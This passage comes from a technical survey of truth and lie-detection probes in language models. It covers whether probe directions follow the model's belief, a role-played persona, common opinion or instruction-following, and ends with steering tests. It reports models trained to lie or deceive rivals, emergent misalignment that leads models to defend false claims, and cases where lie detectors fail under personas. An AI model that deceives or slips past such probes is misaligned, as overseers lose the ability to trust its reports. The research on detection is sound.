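The quirky models are old and small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters. Their two speakers come from narrow training that changed each model as little as possible. Retraining all the weights instead lowered the best method's recovery in the harder test from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. Mallen and colleagues also doubt that the result extends to every persona. They think it implausible that, in most contexts, a base model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows.

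Training a model to give false answers may also change what it represents as true. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cooney and colleagues finding that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they deny. The quirky models seem less affected. A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. The correct answer could therefore still be read from the activations, although that alone doesn't make it a belief.

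Al Zami and colleagues tested speaker directions on four models, chiefly Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play deceptive and honest roles, then took the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of role. They applied the resulting directions to cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though earlier tests had shown it knew. Such a lie can use exactly the same words as an honest denial.

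On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies had the same text, "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, every role-play direction scored within the range that random directions reached on these replies. The main directions did no better on Qwen and reached the edge of the range on Gemma, although one exceeded it on Mistral. The directions had mostly been responding to the wording of the replies, the same problem that appeared with the film reviews on a much older model.

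Al Zami and colleagues then built a different direction by keeping the speaker and the reply fixed. They compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, and put the same denial after each one. On two models, this direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording. It barely did so on a third model and failed on the fourth. Matching the replies didn't remove every confound, because the questions still differed. A simple text classifier distinguished the two kinds of question 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a later set of closely matched pairs.

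The result can also depend on which word's activation the experimenter reads. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models with 7 and 14 billion parameters short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for the part of the activation that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief, and found that changing it also affected answers about the real cup. Across three models, the effect on answers about reality was 87–95% as large as the effect on answers about belief. This part of the activation therefore held a colour but did not determine whether it was the colour Anna believed the cup to be or its real colour.

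A separate part of the activation, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or with reality. But in one model, a probe at the colour word, earlier in the text, could already tell perfectly whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. An experimenter who used only one position could therefore wrongly conclude that a direction doesn't depend on the speaker, when the model uses information about the speaker at a later position. These texts state both the belief and the truth, so the results don't show where a model stores beliefs it learned in training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines that question in recent chat models.

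### A direction that never moves may be social consensus

What most people believe about the Earth's orbit doesn't depend on whether an encyclopedia or an astronomer is speaking. So if the statements are ordinary facts like this one, a direction that represents common opinion could produce every number in the two-by-two table, with an effect of 3.5 for truth and 0.5 for endorsement.

A direction that tracks the model's own beliefs and one that tracks common opinion should score popular misconceptions differently. If the model represents as false the claim that the Earth and Sun are closest in the northern summer, the first direction should score the claim near −1.7, the average for false statements. The second should score it about 1.8, the average for true ones. Neither score should change much with the speaker, so adding more speakers won't help to choose between the directions. Schouten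 and colleagues avoided mentioning particular people in their texts to reduce the risk of picking up those people's beliefs. They acknowledge that this does not solve the problem of separating a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

Setting the text in another society would change what people around the writer believe. In a letter from the year 1400, a direction that tracks those people's beliefs should classify "the Earth orbits the Sun" as false. But a direction that tracks what people believe today could classify the claim as it did before, and the model's own belief could also stay the same.

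A direction can also be stable because it represents something other than truth. On the PolitiFact statements, nearly all the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried followed political stance when the prompt asked about factual correctness, and all of them did when it asked about political stance. Someone who looked only for stability across the two prompts would have chosen political stance.

### The model's own belief may appear only under some prompts

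If a direction's scores change when the implied speaker changes, the direction may represent what the speaker believes, or the model may have stopped judging whether the statement is true. With the plain TruthfulQA prompt, Chinchilla's activations showed no clear division between true and false answers, but some division appeared when the instructions asked for careful, literal answers. If the model computes an answer's truth only when the task seems to require it, a direction for the model's own belief will look unreliable across prompts, and the experimenter may reject the right candidate.

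How the scores change can suggest what a direction represents. Suppose true statements score 2.0 along a direction and false ones score −1.8 under one prompt. If the scores become −1.9 and 2.1 when the speaker is someone who denies the truth, the direction probably tracks what the speaker would say. If they shrink to 0.2 and −0.1, the direction no longer separates true statements from false ones, either because the model isn't distinguishing them or because it now represents the distinction along another direction.

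When CCS fails under a new prompt, a probe trained with labels under that prompt can help show whether the information is missing or CCS just didn't find it. Mallen and colleagues varied the style and wording of their prompts on Mistral 7B. In the harder test, CCS's recovery fell from 67% to −1%, but the labelled probe's recovery on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, so the information was still there. When they ended the varied texts with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52%.

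That closing question might bring out the model's own view, or it might imply a fact-checker and bring out that speaker's view instead. Choosing the prompt with the highest accuracy requires known answers, and the fact-checker could also get all of those right.

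## Do truth probes follow a role-played character or the default assistant?

When a chat model plays a Ptolemaic astronomer and says that the Sun orbits the Earth, a truth probe might score the sentence as true because the astronomer believes it, or as false because the default assistant doesn't. Two studies from 2026 tested this on recent models, and their results seem to conflict. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that ordinary role-play hardly moves the probe scores of a character's false beliefs towards "true". But in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many probes stop separating true answers from false ones when the model plays a character.

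### Falsehoods that an era believed

Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas: ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 240 false statements on similar topics. The persona would have accepted 120 of them (*era-believed*) and rejected the other 120 (*era-false*). For Darwin, the claim that light travels through an invisible aether is era-believed, while the claim that Australia lies north of the equator would be era-false.

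Both kinds of statement are false today, so only a direction that follows the speaker should separate them when the model becomes Darwin.

The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, as a check. There were four ways of producing a persona:

- *Prompting*: a system prompt describes the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- *In-context learning*: the prompt contains up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the person's life, without naming the person.
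- *Persona fine-tuning*: the model trains on 300 answers written in character.
- *Character training*: the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains on self-descriptions written as the character.

For comparison, they tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. After training on bad medical advice, the Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, compared with none before.

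The role-play mostly worked. Llama answered every question about its identity in character when given a persona prompt, and 98% of them after persona fine-tuning. With in-context learning, it answered in character only about 50% of the time, even with 32 facts, because it rarely recognised the more obscure people.

### How far did the scores move?

The truth probe came from 800 true and 800 false plain statements. Sturgeon and colleagues applied it to the last token of each test statement, which they placed in the user's turn. Fine-tuning can change the range of a probe's scores, so they rescaled each score s:

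calibrated score = (s − m_false)/(m_true − m_false)

Here m_false and m_true are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements. After rescaling, a typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. If the averages are −3 and 5, a statement whose raw score rises from −1.0 to −0.6 moves from 0.25 to 0.30 after rescaling, a shift of +0.05.

These are the main results on Llama. The last column gives the share of false claims that the model defended when a user challenged them.

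| Training | Shift | What the shift measures | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise in era-believed statements | 14% |
| Character training | +0.124 | Rise in era-believed statements relative to era-false ones | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise in claims that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators | 56% |

The shifts are not quite comparable, because they measure different things and come from different layers (30 for character training and 56 for emergent misalignment). At layer 56, the shift for character training was +0.201. This is probably more reliable than the layer 30 figure, because a probe trained on plain text separated true from false statements in chat format with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

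The size of the shift also depends on the probe. Character training changed the truth direction considerably, with an average cosine of 0.40 between the old and new directions, compared with 0.82 for persona fine-tuning. The shift of +0.201 comes from probes retrained on each character-trained model. The original model's probe and scale gave only +0.04, while the original direction with a new scale gave +0.39. All three shifts are positive, so character training probably moved era-believed statements towards "true", but how far is unclear.

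Retraining a probe for each condition can create a difference that isn't in the activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit and told them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For one wording of the instructions, a probe retrained on that wording and a probe trained on another wording were both perfect with allies. With rivals, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while the other probe had 0.986 on the same activations. The emergent misalignment result holds up under this comparison, since the original probe gave an even larger shift than the retrained one.

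### Prompts lower almost everything

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original probe and compared its raw scores with and without the persona. At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the scores of era-false statements by 1.88 on average and those of era-believed statements by 0.91. Scores for era-true statements, which are true and would be accepted by the persona, fell by 1.61. Era-believed statements therefore gained 0.97 relative to era-false ones, but neither kind moved towards "true".

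Part of this gap has little to do with the particular character. The gap on Llama was 0.88 with 32 facts about the persona's own life, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, only the persona's own facts produced a positive gap.

Controls like these matter because Schouten and colleagues found that probes can be sensitive to irrelevant text. They divided the change in a probe's score caused by irrelevant text by the change caused by a relevant premise. For a labelled probe trained on science answers without premises, the ratio on Llama-2-7b was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so irrelevant text moved the score about as much as evidence did. Training the probe on answers that followed relevant premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

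### Standing by a false claim

A model should be less likely to abandon a claim if it believes it. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by writing a false claim into the model's own turn and having the user reply that many experts disagree. Another model then judged whether the first model's answer defended the claim.

After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 14% of era-believed claims, 65% of era-true claims and 0.5% of era-false claims when a user objected, so it didn't give way to every objection. It often stayed in character while withdrawing a claim, as Darwin might if he had changed his mind about the aether.

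Character training raised the defence rate for era-believed claims to 62%. On the retrained probe, truths that the persona's era rejected fell by 0.146 relative to truths that it accepted, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The lighter methods had no significant effect of this kind. The character-trained model thus accepted more of the era's errors and rejected more of what the era didn't know, which is better evidence of a changed worldview than the defence rate alone.

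Character training had a slightly larger effect than emergent misalignment on the defence rate, but a smaller effect on the probe scores. For emergent misalignment, the 56% defence rate covers 13 categories, including plain errors of fact, while the +0.28 probe shift covers only two. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, even where the probe scores had barely moved. A model can therefore defend false claims more often without any visible change in what it represents as true.

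Probe scores matched behaviour a little better for individual statements. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended about 7% of the claims believed in the persona's era when their probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% when they were one standard deviation above. The correlation between probe score and behaviour within a persona averaged 0.21.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. Two models were each trained on about 7,000 examples with the same settings. The one trained to play Ada Lovelace shifted by +0.17 and defended 3% of its false claims, while the misaligned one shifted by +0.44 and defended 46%.

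### What does a cosine of −0.003 show?

To test whether the truth probe was measuring what an era endorsed, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2% accurate, but the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003. The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, as two randomly chosen directions would be.

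This is evidence that the truth probe and the endorsement probe measure different things. The truth probe's average scores also support this conclusion. They were +0.41 for era-true statements, −0.97 for era-false ones and −1.10 for era-believed ones, so era endorsement did not make false statements score as true.

However, directions at right angles can still give related scores, as the earlier example with noisy copies showed. The correlation between the two probes' scores would have been more informative than the angle between their directions, especially in Llama 3.3 70B. The model's activations have 8,192 entries, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that most of the variation in its test data lay along fewer than 100 dimensions.

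The endorsement probe may also detect something simpler than a belief. Statements about aether or bad air sound like old textbooks, so the probe could learn to recognise old theories without representing whether Darwin accepts them. For character training, Sturgeon and colleagues removed the endorsement direction from the activations and found that 61% of the shift on Llama remained, so a preference for old-fashioned topics is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

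Nor does the cosine rule out a direction for common modern opinion, which also rejects the aether.

### Two answers from the same character

von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas who contradict basic facts. Some exist today, such as a flat-earther, some are fictional, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and some are historical, including a Ptolemaic astronomer. They collected 1,486 yes/no questions on which a persona is wrong. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered every question twice, once as the default assistant and once as the persona. This gave 1,486 × 2 × 3 = 8,916 answers.

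A probe can separate true answers from false ones without detecting truth if each answer is tested with the prompt that produced it. Every true answer then follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe that only detected a word in the persona prompt, such as "astronomer", would separate them perfectly.

To solve this, they placed both answers under the same persona prompt. The astronomer now says in one text that the Earth goes round the Sun and in another that it doesn't. A detector of the word "astronomer" gives both texts the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

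The shared prompt also sets truth against endorsement, because the speaker denies the true answer and endorses the false one. In the invented two-by-two table from the previous section, a true statement that the speaker denies scores 1.6 and a false one that the speaker endorses scores −1.4. The difference is

1.6 − (−1.4) = 3.0 = 3.5 − 0.5

which is the effect of truth minus the effect of endorsement. This holds for any such table. If endorsement affects a probe's scores more than truth does, the difference becomes negative and the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

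On Llama, a probe trained to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest had an AUROC of 0.862 with the original prompts and 0.438 with the shared persona prompt. Another probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the activation at the model's yes/no answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually gave the truth a higher lie score than the falsehood.

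These drops could have happened because the true answers were no longer in the context that produced them. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by putting both answers under the default assistant's prompt instead. The AUROCs were then 0.819 and 0.991, so moving an answer to another prompt isn't enough to explain the drops.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

A probe that fails under the shared prompt might be following the character's beliefs, or it might be following something else that usually accompanies truth. von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth and a possible confounder point in opposite directions:

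- *Likelihood*: the model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with many wrong answers already given. The wrong answer to the next question is then always the more likely continuation.
- *Persona belief*: the prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts Nora's belief without breaking an instruction.
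- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other questions require round brackets, so the shape alone doesn't reveal the answer.

In each test, a probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the confounder should have an AUROC near 0. The table gives results for five of the probes on Llama.

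| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question about lying | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
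| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the nine probes tested (eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat format) scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception scored only 0.196 on the answers in their original prompts, so it did not reliably detect truth.

The persona belief test is the most direct test of whether probes follow a character, and most of the earlier probes did reasonably well on it with Llama. The probe based on a follow-up question scored 0.993. Its failure under the shared prompt therefore looks more like obedience to the prompt than a general tendency to accept whatever the current character believes, since a prompt to be a dogmatic astronomer also instructs the model to answer like one.

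Obedience can't be the whole explanation either. The probe trained on paired replies scored lowest on compliance but did well under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the probe based on a follow-up question passed all three tests with at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't identified. The tests are also narrow. Their questions are so similar that a small but consistent difference between the two answers can push an AUROC close to 0 or 1.

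Jayabahu's game shows how ordinary training data can produce such failures. With an ally, the true bit is also the answer that the instructions require, so a probe trained only on allies can't distinguish the two. In a version of Gemma 2 that had learned to deceive rivals, this probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The required answer with a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so its AUROC for the required answer was 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. A probe trained on both allies and rivals identified the true bit perfectly from the same activations. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the model no longer represents the truth. However, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

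### Training on answers that disobey

von Klinski and colleagues designed their new probe's training data to separate truth from obedience. The data consist of simple facts about the locations of cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some are ordinary statements and some are negated. In the rest, the system prompt tells the model always to give one answer, such as "No", and the user asks a question to which that answer is wrong, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. The models gave the obedient reply more than 99% of the probability, so likelihood and compliance both pointed to the wrong label.

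The probe reads the activation at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, which is the same token in every example. Under the shared persona prompt, it reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

The disobedient answers account for only part of the improvement. On Llama, a probe trained on plain statements, without chat formatting, scored 0.607 when applied to the last token of the answer and 0.898 when applied to the end marker. Putting the statements in chat format gave 0.885, and adding the disobedient answers raised this to 0.975. On the compliance test, however, the disobedient answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000. The perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, since the training data were designed to remove these confounders. The result with personas is more impressive because the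 training data contained no personas.

The probe performed worst on fictional characters. On Llama it scored 0.998 for the Ptolemaic astronomer but 0.892 for the wizard, and on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all kinds of examples together, including these role-play examples, worked well. Both results suggest that the model still has a direction for factual truth during role-play, but that probes trained on ordinary data often don't find it.

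### Why both studies can be right

The two studies differ in who makes the statement. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, a user tells Darwin that light travels through an aether, and the model could represent the claim as false without stepping out of character. In the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the character makes the claim, in words the model wrote. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the assistant's turn didn't significantly change their results, so this difference matters less than it might seem.

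Differences between the probes matter more. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain facts, much like the plain-statement probe that scored only 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. That low score may come from the change in format and not from the persona. The plain-statement probe used layer 18, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that a plain-text probe can fail on chat-formatted statements in Llama's earlier layers. The jump to 0.898 at the end marker supports this explanation.

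The studies also measure different things. The contrast between era-believed and era-false statements shows how much endorsement changes the scores of false statements. The shared persona prompt shows whether that effect is larger than the effect of truth. After persona fine-tuning, era-believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale and era-true statements averaged 0.86. Truths that the era rejected did not score significantly lower than era-true statements. A probe like this should usually rank a truth the character denies above a falsehood the character believes, as the new probe does.

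For prompted role-play about settled facts, the answer depends on the probe. Some directions still separate true statements from false ones, while the readings from others change with the instructions or some other feature of the prompt.

Whether a probe follows the persona also depends on the subject. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them while Llama 3.1 8B answered as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Accuracy on ordinary facts stayed high except in one case, where it fell from 97% to 88%. On disputed political claims, the same probes followed the persona. For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, a linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one.

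Stability on ordinary facts is weak evidence that a probe does not follow the character, because Democrats and Republicans agree on those facts and a probe that did follow the character would also be stable. The results on disputed claims show that a probe can be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary facts and still follow a character on questions where people disagree.

### Representations can change during a conversation

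All these tests used short prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied what happens over several turns, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions at different points in a conversation and added up a margin over the questions:

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the false answer]

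A positive margin means that the probe tends to favour factual answers, and a negative one means that it has reversed.

In one conversation, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. In another, it discussed its own consciousness. By the end of each conversation, the margin on questions about its topic had become negative, while the margin on general science questions stayed positive. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, but on general questions only from 99% to 95%.

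The reversal happened even though Lampinen and colleagues had tried to make the probe robust by including a game called opposite day in its training data. In this game the model has to give wrong answers, which resemble the disobedient answers in the new probe's training data.

A lasting change of belief is an unlikely explanation. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representation flipped back and forth with the side it was playing. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation the model had taken part in. A clearly fictional story had much less effect, even when it was about a conscious language model. After the chakras conversation, asking the model to review its answers for problems partly reversed the change. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations were adapting to the role the model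 was playing.

Schouten and colleagues compared versions of the model OLMo-7b with and without instruction tuning. In the later layers of the tuned version, truth scores depended more on whether an earlier sentence had asserted or denied a premise, and less on the model's own judgment of that premise. A chat model that treats earlier assertions as true could build on its own false claims as a conversation continues.

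Unsupervised search with CCS was even less stable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that got at least 90% of general questions right with no prior conversation. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on general questions.

It isn't clear whether the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues would still work in these conversations. They tested it only on single questions and answers and left longer conversations to future work. The chakras conversation would be a better test than the one about consciousness, because nobody has settled whether a language model has experiences.

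### The assistant's belief or the facts?

von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect departures from the assistant's default belief, meaning what it consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To establish this, they asked the assistant each question five times. They then discarded every question on which its answer disagreed with the facts.

This suited their purpose of testing whether a probe could recover knowledge that the model clearly has. But in every remaining case, the default belief is also the correct answer. A probe would therefore score perfectly whether it tracked the facts, the assistant's belief, or what well-informed people think today. The AUROC of 0.976 shows that the probe usually doesn't follow the character, but not which of these three it follows.

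If the default assistant repeats the popular misconception about the northern summer and the Ptolemaic astronomer contradicts it, the astronomer's correct answer is a lie by the definition in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. A probe for the assistant's belief should score that answer as false, while a probe for the facts should score it as true. To tell which kind of probe they have, researchers need questions that the assistant reliably gets wrong, either because it picked up a common error or because they trained a false claim into it.

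## Does the model use the direction when it reasons and acts?

A direction can classify statements the same way under every speaker and still have no effect on what the model does. Suppose an activation is (1.1, 0.9) for true statements and (−1.1, −0.9) for false ones, and no later layer uses the second entry. A probe that reads the second entry is perfectly accurate, but changing that entry would not change the output.

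Models that act as agents show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and open a door in a small maze. Before the model started reasoning about a move, a probe could tell from its activations whether it had the key, with 100% accuracy in situations that were not in the probe's training data. But the model still made bad moves. In three of its failures, it chose to move into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way.

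Use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief. To test it, an experimenter has to change the activation while the model runs and see what else changes.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1, so that v · h is the score.

- *Steering* replaces h with h + αv. This raises the score by α, or lowers it if α is negative.
- *Ablation* replaces h with h − (v · h)v, which makes the score zero and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.
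- *Activation swapping*, also called activation patching, runs the model on two texts, A and B, and puts an activation from A into the run on B. A narrower version swaps only the score along v, replacing h_B with h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.6. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which has a score of 4.6. Ablation gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of 0. If the score in the other text is −1, swapping gives (0.84, −1.88).

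### *The Geometry of Truth* and inference-time intervention

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used swapping to find where Llama 2 models store information about whether a statement is true. One prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The influential activations were at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and at the last word and full stop of the statement. Marks and Tegmark guessed that this last group held the statement's truth value.

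They then steered at those positions while the model labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The directions came from other material, such as the locations of cities. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Their measure for turning false statements into true ones, the *normalized indirect effect*, is

(D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

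If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.5 for false ones after steering, the effect is 1.1/1.4 ≈ 0.79. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

These are the effects of directions fitted to statements about cities and their negations.

| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
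|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means (the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones) had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false training statements. Its lead was wide in the smaller model and often narrow in the larger one.

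A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction that separates likely from unlikely continuations, using text with no factual content. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means version of this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because likelihood and truth were closely correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95). They acknowledge that such simple statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

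Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reduced a model's factual errors without retraining it, using a steering method they called inference-time intervention. According to Schouten and colleagues, the method finds directions that correlate with truth, by logistic regression, CCS or a difference of means, and shifts the activations along them as the model answers. Marks and Tegmark describe the questions as intentionally misleading. A push towards common opinion shouldn't help with questions that invite popular errors, so the improvement counts against common opinion as an explanation. But a push towards the manner of a careful fact-checker would help, whatever the model believed.

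### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Suppose an activation has the form (t + n, n), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the sentence is. The most accurate probe has direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second entry from the first and leaves t. The difference of means is (2, 0), because n averages out.

A false statement with formality n = 0.5 has activation (−0.5, 0.5). Adding (2, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5), the activation of a true statement that is just as formal. Adding (1, −1), the probe's direction, gives (0.5, −0.5). The probe gives both results the same truth score, but steering along its direction has also changed the formality from 0.5 to −0.5.

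Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ records how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, w is almost the same as Δμ. As λ gets smaller, w corrects more for unrelated variation, as (1, −1) does in the example.

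For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for the right answer only 21–64% as much as Δμ did, with the same side effects on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. Δμ was the worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60–0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.96–0.98 for the best probes.

An experimenter who steers only along a probe's own direction could therefore reject a candidate that the model uses. It seems safer to sort statements by whether the candidate classifies them as true or false, then steer along the difference between the two groups' average activations.

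### Recent tests of answers, inferences and choices

Work from 2026 confirms that steering can change a model's answers about what is true. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along a difference of means switched models' true/false labels in almost every case, except in Qwen. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction for correctness had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points across 617 questions. Two control directions, one random and one at right angles to the learned direction, each had an effect of less than one point.

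Other results are weaker. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the directions that worked for one kind of truth increased Llama 8B's preference for correct answers over wrong ones by 0.05 on average in log-probability, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The direction that worked for every kind of truth reduced this preference by 0.07. One explanation the paper offers is that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the direction that best meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity may fail their standard of use.

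*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a clearer failure on 25 prompts where the model suppressed a true answer that its activations contained. Ablating the direction that a probe used to detect falsehood did not restore the true answer on any of them, even though the ablation covered every word position in a band of layers. Ablating the direction for the false word itself restored the true answer on 11.

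All of these experiments measure what the model says about the claim or question it is given, whereas Schouten and colleagues tested an inference. They gave Llama-2-13b a science question with supporting premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and a proposed answer about when its days are shortest. Without changing the text, they moved the premises' activations towards "false". The proposed answer became less probable if the premises supported it and more probable if they contradicted it, with a largest change of about ten percentage points. Steering the premises therefore had some influence on the answer, although they measured this influence along the same direction that they had used for steering.

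*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the largest effect on choices. When Gemma 3 27B could either answer a question or abstain, steering it from low to high confidence cut abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", which raised abstentions by 18–44 percentage points among uncertain wrong answers but by only 2–5 points among confident wrong answers. A random direction with the same side effects raised abstentions among the uncertain wrong answers by only 1–9 points.

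Both directions may partly represent the model's decision to abstain rather than a belief that leads to it. The confidence direction came from comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, and the model abstained on most of the questions that defined "unknown".

Okcu and colleagues gained only limited control over the model's moves in the maze by editing its activations while it reasoned, but they redirected its moves by transplanting written reasoning from another decision. A belief may therefore affect a reasoning model's action mainly through the text the model writes before acting, and a test that edits activations after that text is complete could miss the belief.

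### A proposed test across speakers

To choose among candidate directions, an experimenter needs to know which one affects many kinds of task, whoever is speaking. Changing the model's own belief should alter its inferences, choices and calculations, even in tasks where nobody asserts the claim, whereas changing a persona's belief should alter only what that persona says or does. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are predictions. Schouten and colleagues have run an experiment similar to its inference part. For the part about speakers, they report that Zhu and colleagues improved a model's performance on questions about what characters believe by steering it along their belief directions.

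Take the claim that the Earth and Sun are closest in the northern summer. In the invented table, the model's own belief rejects it, common opinion accepts it and the Ptolemaic astronomer rejects it. The real distance is about 147.1 million km in early January and 152.1 million km in early July. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so a solar panel on a satellite that produces 1,000 watts in early January produces

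1,000 × (147.1/152.1)² ≈ 935 watts

in early July. A model that had the two dates the wrong way round should get 1,000 × (152.1/147.1)² ≈ 1,069 watts.

The claim has to appear somewhere in the prompt. A truth direction applies to every statement, so adding it at every word would push the model to accept everything, not just this claim. The experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Start the prompt with a list of unmarked sentences from a quiz, including the claim, without saying who believes them.
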